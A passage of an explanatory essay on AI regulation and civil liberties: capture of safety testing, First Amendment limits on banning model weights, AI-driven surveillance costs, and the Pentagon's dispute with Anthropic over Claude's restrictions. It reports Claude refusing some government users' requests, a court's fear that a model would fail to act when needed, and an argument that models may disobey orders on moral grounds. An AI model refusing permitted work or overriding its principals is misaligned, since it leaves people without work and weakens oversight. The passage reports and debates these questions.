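Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An established developer may welcome expensive tests because they keep out competitors, so a smaller rival has reason to be suspicious when Amodei proposes a testing law and Anthropic pays to promote it. The 737 MAX is another reason for suspicion, because Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on it. Anthropic's severity scale has the same problem, since the results will affect the companies drafting it.

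Compute and revenue thresholds protect small companies from this, but not a well-funded newcomer that is about to cross them. Ball favours a system devised by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in which private evaluators compete while public officials set the goals and supervise the evaluators. Competition could make evaluators better at their work, but if developers choose and pay them, it could also make them lenient, as it did with the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

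An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to prevent this. Factories there used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random and paid from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. An AI law could copy all three features cheaply. But there are far fewer AI evaluators than pollution auditors, and many have worked for the developers or hope to, so random assignment would achieve less.

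### Polls and the November election

Most Americans seem to want binding rules on AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

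Both surveys predate the June shutdown, and neither included a question about who should hold the power to stop a model. Answers to such a question could depend heavily on its wording. People may say yes to "Should the government be able to stop an unsafe AI?" but no to "Should the commerce secretary be able to switch off a product you use without publishing the evidence?", even though both could describe the events of June.

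The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 are even harder to interpret as consent. Voters chose between candidates who also disagreed about prices, immigration and the president, and no national vote was held on AI. The industry also paid for some of the arguments voters heard. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates in favour of regulation, while investors and executives opposed to strict state rules put more than $100 million into a rival group. The election does give the new Congress the authority to pass a law, a form of consent that the June directive lacked.

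Even overwhelming public support would not settle what officials may do to the minority who disagree. In 1943, with the country at war, the US Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag, even though the salute was popular. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "depend on the outcome of no elections". A majority can decide how much risk from AI the country should accept and which authority should enforce the limit. But a developer that loses its product, or a customer who loses access to it, is still entitled to know the reason and to have someone outside that authority judge whether the reason is sound.

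## Testing restrictions on publication, code and private computing

After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, people could still publish anything they knew about how such models work. Some proposals would forbid people to publish technical knowledge or a model's weights because someone else might misuse them. Others would limit how much computing power a person may own.

A ban on spreading knowledge usually restricts liberty more than a ban on a harmful act. A law against making nerve gas restricts only people who want nerve gas, but a law against explaining how to make it would also restrict chemists, doctors who treat poisoning, and journalists who investigate whether an army's stocks are safe. To catch offenders, the police would have to monitor what people send one another. The ban would also hide some of the evidence that citizens need to judge whether it is justified.

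American law therefore mostly punishes the act itself, or help given with a criminal purpose. For example, a 1999 federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student does. This approach works badly for the worst dangers, because a developer that publishes a dangerous model probably has no such intent, and the threat of prison may not deter someone who wants to start a pandemic.

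### How American courts test a restriction on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. Judges ask whether a law restricts speech and, if so, whether the restriction depends on what the speaker says. A ban on criticising the mayor is content-based, while a limit on loudspeakers at night is content-neutral because it applies whatever the message.

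| Kind of law | Test | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts conduct, not speech | Rational basis | The law has a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose |
| Restricts speech but is content-neutral | Intermediate scrutiny | It serves an important purpose other than suppressing speech, and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary |
| Content-based | Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling purpose, and no less restrictive measure would work as well |

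Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The public never sees what the censor suppressed, so it cannot tell whether the censor was right. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government had to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

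A rule requiring a licence to publish is also a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set three conditions for such a rule: the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

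Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A person who works out a weapon design from library books may not be free to publish it, even if they have never seen a government document.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren did so in March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He weighed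 the serious damage to press freedom from wrongly stopping the article against the possible nuclear annihilation from wrongly allowing it.

Warren compared the worst outcomes of the two mistakes but said little about how likely they were. An article that saved a government a few months of work would have raised the risk of annihilation only slightly. He also assumed that people can always overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law, which anyone who fears lasting tyranny would dispute.

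A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found that a government report containing all three of the bomb's key concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, because an official had declassified it by mistake. In June, Warren still kept the injunction in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) opinion. He couldn't tell whether foreign scientists or spies had seen the report, and held that the mistake had not legally put it in the public domain.

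By then, parts of the debate over secrecy were themselves classified. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at a national laboratory wrote a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Judge Warren also issued a classified opinion that the defendants weren't allowed to read.

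In September a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, about the hydrogen bomb. The government stopped trying to block publication the next day, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* had already spent US$150,000 on lawyers, and it printed Morland's article that November. An appeals court cancelled the injunction without deciding whether Warren had been right, so it is still unsettled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

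The injunction delayed publication by about six months and made the secret much more famous. It bound only one magazine, so other people could still work out the same facts and publish them. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, but no public evidence shows that either learned anything from Morland. His article was less dangerous than Warren feared, partly because using it still required plutonium and a large industry.

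### The fight over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the 1990s ordinary computers could encrypt messages well enough to keep governments from reading them, and the American government tried two ways of limiting this loss of access.

In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each keep half of it. With every call, the chip sent a data field that police could use to unscramble the conversation once they had legal authority and both halves of the key. Manufacturers didn't have to use the chip, and few people wanted a telephone whose key was held by the government.

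In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the police access built into the Clipper encryption chip. Each call carried a data field that police needed to unscramble it. The receiving chip checked only a 16-bit code to see whether this field was genuine, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random fields until one passed, then make a scrambled call that the police couldn't read. The government abandoned Clipper within a few years.

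The second was export control. Officials classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies freely export only weak versions, with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, a Berkeley student using about 250 workstations found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

The export rules also restricted scientists. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the rules covered encryption programs but not hash functions, the fingerprinting methods that proof of training relies on. He wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, his paper about it, or even his instructions in English, although it later exempted the paper.

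The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The judges held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the decision. The rules therefore failed the *Freedman* conditions. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs.

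The Commerce Department let Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said he might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It indicated that judges should use intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The court sent the case back to a lower court because the government had just relaxed the export rules.

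Both decisions are weaker precedents than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. According to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government settled before they could rule. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

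Officials predicted that strong encryption would help terrorists, drug traffickers and foreign armies hide their communications. Their opponents predicted that the controls would fail because foreigners could write the same software, and that they would leave ordinary people exposed to criminals. Encryption now protects most web traffic and billions of people's messages, so both predictions can be checked.

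The officials were right that criminals would use encryption, and investigators do lose evidence because of it, including in cases of child abuse. But the police found other ways in. In 2020, for instance, European police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted telephone network popular with criminals, which led to more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI also exaggerated the problem. It claimed that it couldn't open nearly 7,800 phones, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. The true number was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000.

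Opponents of restrictions on encryption have the better record. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using weak export-grade encryption, fifteen years after the American government relaxed its export rules. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into the systems that American telephone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and American officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

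This is good evidence against giving the police a master key, but it does not show that every restriction on software is a mistake. Encryption mostly protects its users, and one criminal's use of it does limited damage. In *Bernstein* the government did not argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would be a much harder case.

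### Are weights speech?

There is a serious argument that the First Amendment protects a model's weights, even though they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that the Constitution protects what AI models write because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He also compares developers to editors, because they choose the training data, the model's objectives and its guardrails. A defender of open weights can add that the weights embody these choices, so publishing them means publishing the result of editorial work.

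Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks model weights are a working device rather than speech, because people use them mainly to make a computer do something and even an expert can't understand them without running them or analysing them by computer. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock, but this doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would protect almost every object and act.

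Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights file itself. But he concedes that the government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody can read its object code, and that restricting weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. Most people use models through a company's servers, so a ban on publishing weights would usually leave them with access. It would burden a hospital that wants to keep patients' data on its own machines, or someone whose government blocks the servers, more heavily.

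The reason for the restriction matters too. If officials ban the weights of a hacking agent because it breaks into computers by itself, they are treating it as a tool. Banning a model because people can learn too much virology from it is much closer to banning a textbook, since the objection is to the information it provides, and a judge might well apply strict scrutiny. The government can still win under a demanding test, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups even though the ban restricted speech because of its content.

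As of late 2026, no American court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. The closest ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), on computer files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. Defense Distributed lost because it hadn't given enough facts about how people use its files, even though a lower court had told it what was missing.

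Under this ruling, a developer who wanted First Amendment protection for its model weights would have to show that people use them to express something. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, which might be enough for some models. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

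Other recent AI cases concern different questions. In March a federal judge in California decided that a state law requiring developers to summarise their training data was probably constitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). In August another federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, according to GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic's First Amendment Rights*.

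### Publishing, running and testing

A law can forbid people to publish a model, forbid them to run it, or require tests before its release. A ban on publishing is easy to enforce against a known developer, but it has to take effect before the model is released, since nobody can recall the copies. It also doesn't bind the Chinese companies behind most of the leading open models. To keep their models out, the government would have to stop Americans from downloading them, which raises Barthold's point about the right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

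A ban on running a model restricts conduct more directly than it restricts publication. Officials can enforce it against cloud companies without much intrusion. But if people can run the model at home, the police would have to search private computers to enforce the ban, so it could restrict liberty more than a ban on publishing would.

Mandatory tests are less restrictive if a developer only has to run them and report the results. They still raise a speech question, because the state is making a company say something, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that some disclosure duties may be unconstitutional. If the developer can't publish a model until it passes, the test is a licence. A careful legislature would then meet the *Freedman* conditions even without knowing whether model weights are speech.

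Amodei wants safety tests to cover powerful open models as well as closed ones. According to SiliconANGLE, he says that Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But the tests could lead to a ban on some open models. A company can fix a closed model by adding a filter, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filter. An open model might therefore fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities would pass.

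### The right to compute

Some legislators want to protect private computing before anyone tries to cap it. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first state law to do so. It requires state restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest if they infringe people's rights to property and free expression. This is essentially strict scrutiny. The act's definition of computing resources includes hardware, software, algorithms and networks, and it counts permits and tests as possible restrictions.

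The act lists four compelling interests:

- making critical infrastructure that AI controls have a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres, such as noise

The list isn't exhaustive, so Montana could also argue that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest. The bill's title originally called for "shutdown capabilities" in AI-controlled infrastructure, but the final law requires only the risk management policy.

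The act is weaker than its name suggests. It binds only state and local government, so it could not block a cap that Congress imposed. A later legislature can also repeal or override it, because it is an ordinary statute. Its protection for "lawful purposes" is also circular, because the state might argue that a training run it had banned was no longer lawful. A judge would probably reject that argument, since it would make the act meaningless.

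New Hampshire considered a similar bill that also relied on the state's constitutional right to privacy. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, supported it, arguing that complicated AI rules would burden small businesses. The bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

If Montana limited private owners to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would, the state would need evidence that somewhat larger clusters can produce a specific danger, and that registering or inspecting them wouldn't work as well. It would also have to explain how the cap helps when residents can rent chips in another state. Defending the cap on these points would be very hard, so it would probably fail. A national cap that applied only to clusters of thousands of chips would be easier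 to justify, but Montana's act doesn't apply to national laws.

### Judging a ban on weights that help make a pathogen

A hypothetical federal law might forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model that would substantially help someone make a pathogen capable of mass killing. The law's aim would be plainly compelling, so the dispute would be over whether the ban would work, whether a milder restriction would be enough, and what harm the ban would do.

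How much the law reduces the danger depends on how many more people the model would enable to make such a pathogen. Suppose 10,000 people can already make one, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing it. Suppose also that a foreign developer will publish an equally capable model in six months, which is roughly the current lag of open models. If publication would raise the number of people to a million, a six-month ban avoids a nearly 5 per cent risk of a release. If it would add only 1,000 people, the ban avoids a risk of about 1 in 20,000.

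Even a 1 in 20,000 chance of a pathogen killing ten million people would mean 500 expected deaths, so officials could justify almost any ban by guessing at the numbers. The law should therefore require evidence from controlled trials. In one group, people with some laboratory training would use the AI model with its safeguards removed, while the other group would have only the internet and existing open models. Both groups would work with harmless organisms on tasks that need the same skills. Neither a virology quiz nor the earlier trial with novices, which found no significant benefit, would be enough.

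A milder measure than the ban would be to require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Congress should do that first, since it restricts nobody's speech. However, some foreign suppliers might not screen, and an attacker may not need to order the most suspicious sequences. Developers could also remove the most dangerous virology from the training data and publish the model trained on the rest. The ban should allow this, and should let developers offer the original model through their own servers or share it with vetted laboratories.

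The law should exempt scientific papers to limit the damage to public debate. It should penalise only the publisher of a model, so that the police have no reason to search the computers of people who download it. The government should have 30 days to justify the ban to a judge who can see the secret evidence, and the developer should have a lawyer with clearance to see it too, as the defendants did in the *Progressive* case. The ban should lapse once an equally capable model is available elsewhere, since the injunction in that case achieved little while the facts were available in libraries.

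With these limits, the law would be justified if a trial showed a large effect. It would probably survive in court if judges treated weights as a device, and it might survive strict scrutiny. But the Pentagon Papers standard could defeat it, because publishing a model doesn't "surely" cause a pandemic, since a stranger would still have to use it. On the public evidence of 2026, officials couldn't yet show an effect large enough to justify banning any particular model. A law covering any model that "could assist" biological weapons work would fail much earlier, because a good biology textbook could also assist that work.

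## Limiting the government's own use of AI for surveillance and force

A government can gain a great deal of power by using AI models itself, even if it passes no safety rules. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that AI removes two old limits on the state: surveillance has always taken a lot of labour, and force has always depended on people who could refuse an order. If he is right, voters who reject safety rules for the sake of liberty still need a way to restrain the police, the intelligence agencies and the army.

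### The cost of watching every camera

If one guard can follow 20 screens and filling a post around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time workers, watching 100 million cameras would take 21 million guards, roughly one in eight American workers. At $40,000 each, they would cost $840 billion a year. The journalist James Ball (2026) argues in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that this kind of shortage of guards has protected people. Cameras cover London, but hardly anyone looks at what they record.

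Patel estimates that AI could analyse the pictures from every security camera in the United States for about $30 billion a year. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which a model processes text and images) and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. A year has about 3.15 million ten-second intervals, so the bill is

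100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1 million ≈ $31.5 billion.

He expects the price of a given capability to fall tenfold every year, which would bring the cost down to about $300 million in two years. If the price instead falls by a factor of *r* each year, the same hundredfold fall takes ln 100 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly fall in price | Time until the bill is about $300 million | Bill after four years |
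|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 17.6 years | $11 billion |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | $390 million |
| 5 times | 2.9 years | $50 million |
| 10 times | 2 years | $3 million |

Patel's number of cameras is reasonable, since the market-research firm IHS Markit forecast about 85 million in the United States by 2021. Published trends also support a fast fall in price. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2024 that the price of a given level of language-model performance was falling by a factor of about ten each year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, depending on the test.

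But those tests mostly involved text, and companies were also cutting prices to win customers. Patel's model is already small and cheap, so it may have less room to improve. The first row of the table shows what happens if only the chips get better. At the other extreme, $3 million would be three cents per camera for a year, which probably wouldn't pay for the electricity, so costs can't keep falling tenfold for long. Even at a threefold rate, the bill in 2030 would be under $400 million. His conclusion that cost will soon stop being an obstacle holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

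The estimate covers only the cost of analysing the video. Shops, landlords and homeowners own most of the cameras, so an agency would first have to obtain the video by consent, purchase or court order, and then pay to transmit it. One frame every ten seconds also misses a lot, because a person walks about 14 metres between frames. Analysing a frame every second would cost $315 billion, although software could save much of that by skipping frames in which nothing moves.

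Automated surveillance still requires some human labour. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day. If the model wrongly flagged one frame in a million, officers would have 864,000 false alarms to check daily. At two minutes each, that would take 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts. Following one known critic is much easier, since the government can ignore everyone else. Automated analysis may therefore be more useful for persecuting opponents than for finding unknown terrorists.

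### Buying data without a warrant

Agencies can also buy personal records from data brokers. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to these brokers, who sell them along with shopping histories and internet records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to demand location histories from a phone company. Government lawyers have interpreted the ruling as covering demands but not purchases, a position the Defense Intelligence Agency reported to Congress in 2021. The National Security Agency has confirmed buying some Americans' internet records without a warrant. The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have decided whether such purchases require one.

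Patel overstates the law when he says that people have no constitutional protection for anything they share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. *Carpenter* is one exception, and a federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant to read stored email. A 1986 statute also forbids phone and internet companies to give most customer records to the government without legal process. But the companies may sell records other than message contents to a private buyer, and the statute doesn't stop that buyer from selling them to the police.

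The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed this gap by forbidding agencies to buy data they otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. It passed the House in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199 but did not pass the Senate. Montana adopted a similar rule for its own officials in May 2025, a month after its Right to Compute Act.

Agencies object that advertisers and foreign spies can buy the same data, so a ban would handicap only the people trying to protect the public. That argument weakened in 2024, when Congress barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. Advertisers also lack the government's power to arrest people. The agencies have a stronger argument when they say that a warrant requires suspicion of a particular person. A ban would end some searches for suspects nobody has identified yet, though those searches also affect the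 largest number of innocent people.

AI makes the gap more important because a purchased database is useful only if somebody can connect its records to people, and AI can help do that. James Ball gives the example of someone who links an anonymous TikTok account to a shop for a discount. A model could use that one record to find the person's name and perhaps their address, then do the same for everyone they talk to.

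### Documented uses and scenarios

American agencies have already put AI and large databases to several such uses:

- In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the surveillance company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for software that helps officials choose people to deport and track their departure.
- ICE officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a stranger's face with government photographs. The news site 404 Media revealed it in June 2025.
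- In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched records from more than 83,000 number-plate cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion, as 404 Media also reported. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.
- The State Department was using AI to review foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas, Axios reported in March 2025.
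- The US military used AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies also used Anthropic's model Claude for much more ordinary work, which helps explain why government orders to remove it in early 2026 affected so many offices.

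James Ball's article opens with a much worse scenario, which he labels hypothetical. Before a protest, federal agents use purchased data to identify the organisers, and hundreds of fake accounts run by AI join their private chat groups. Face-recognition cameras then pick people out as they arrive, and the police make mass arrests. Ball argues that the necessary technology exists and that an administration could at least claim in court that existing law allows it. He may be right about both, but he doesn't show that any American agency has combined these tools this way. Secrecy could hide such an operation, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, but it doesn't show that one has happened.

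### People who can refuse

Patel's examples of refusal are the East German border guards who didn't fire on the crowds in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on as a real attack. The guards are the better example because they faced real people they could have shot. Petrov doubted his instruments, which a well-designed machine might also have done.

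Refusing an order often fails to stop it. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the army went in, and a military court sent him to prison. Refusal can stop an order only when more people refuse than their commanders can replace.

One person can expose a secret programme. If 500 people work on it and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people remain, the chance is 9.6 per cent. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how automation could protect a secret even if every remaining employee were as conscientious as before.

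An AI model can refuse too. Patel thinks models should have a robust moral sense of their own, though he admits that people may disagree about which behavior is virtuous and which is misaligned. He doesn't know who should decide when a model may disobey. Soldiers each have their own conscience, but copies of a model have much the same training, so whoever trains the model largely decides for all of them.

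### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon and Anthropic have been arguing over that kind of control since 2025. The main facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms always forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision.

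That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

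Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth's formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael called Anthropic's attitude hostile and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

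### Two courts

Hegseth had used two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference between the laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
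| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | Against the government, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The judge struck down that designation and the wider boycott | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

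In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had acted without first giving it a hearing. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But officials had not recorded what milder measures they had considered, and by the time of her ruling they had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

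The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the 2018 act doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that because the company trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would fail to act when needed, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

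The two courts' accounts of the technology conflict less than their results do. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems. Katsas was concerned about how the company trains a model before delivering it. That concern is reasonable, since the company's models had already refused requests from government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. But the Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, which would catch many unwanted refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in an unusual battlefield situation.

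Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the act at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor has to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national-security threat. Almost every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so an official could also use the majority's reading against a model that refuses to help with an unlawful search.

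On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and both rulings stand for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had in any case planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

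### Whether a supplier should set limits

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but do not elect Amodei. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, points out that even a contract term as uncontroversial as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. He argues that Anthropic's terms would give a company some say in those decisions.

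There is also a practical objection to the limits, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. Patel, who is otherwise on Anthropic's side, says he would probably have refused to use Claude in Hegseth's place. He compares Anthropic's terms to Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the army's satellite internet if Musk thinks a war unjust.

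These are good reasons to buy from another supplier but, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued during the standoff, they don't justify a boycott. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions when it signed the contract, and it had other suppliers. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, adds that democracy lets elected leaders make decisions about national security but doesn't oblige every citizen to work for them on any terms they set. He also cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to be able to restrict military uses as wanted the military to be unrestricted.

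Wiblin also replies to the investor Marc Andreessen, who mocked people for wanting government control of AI and then objecting when they got it. Someone can consistently support public safety tests and oppose punishing a company over a contract. But Andreessen has a fair point, because the officials who would enforce a safety law may be the same ones who tried to ruin a supplier, and a licensing power would give them a new way to do it.

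The Pentagon also says it doesn't want either of the uses Anthropic refused. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) asks why anyone would then fight over the wording. If mass surveillance is unlawful, a contract for "all lawful uses" already excludes it.

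One answer is that officials decide what counts as lawful, often in secret. The NSA once collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a strained interpretation of a counter-terrorism law. Analysing millions of purchased location records might be lawful today, and an agency would be unlikely to call it mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten adds that secrecy would make an illegal order very hard for Anthropic to challenge. But secrecy also weakens Anthropic's own restrictions, because the company can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and would have had to rely on the department to keep its word.

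A company's refusal is also a weak limit in the long run because a government could use an open model to analyse camera footage instead. Patel expects open models to match the frontier's abilities within about a year, and Epoch AI's measurements suggest a lag of only months.

### The exemptions in European law

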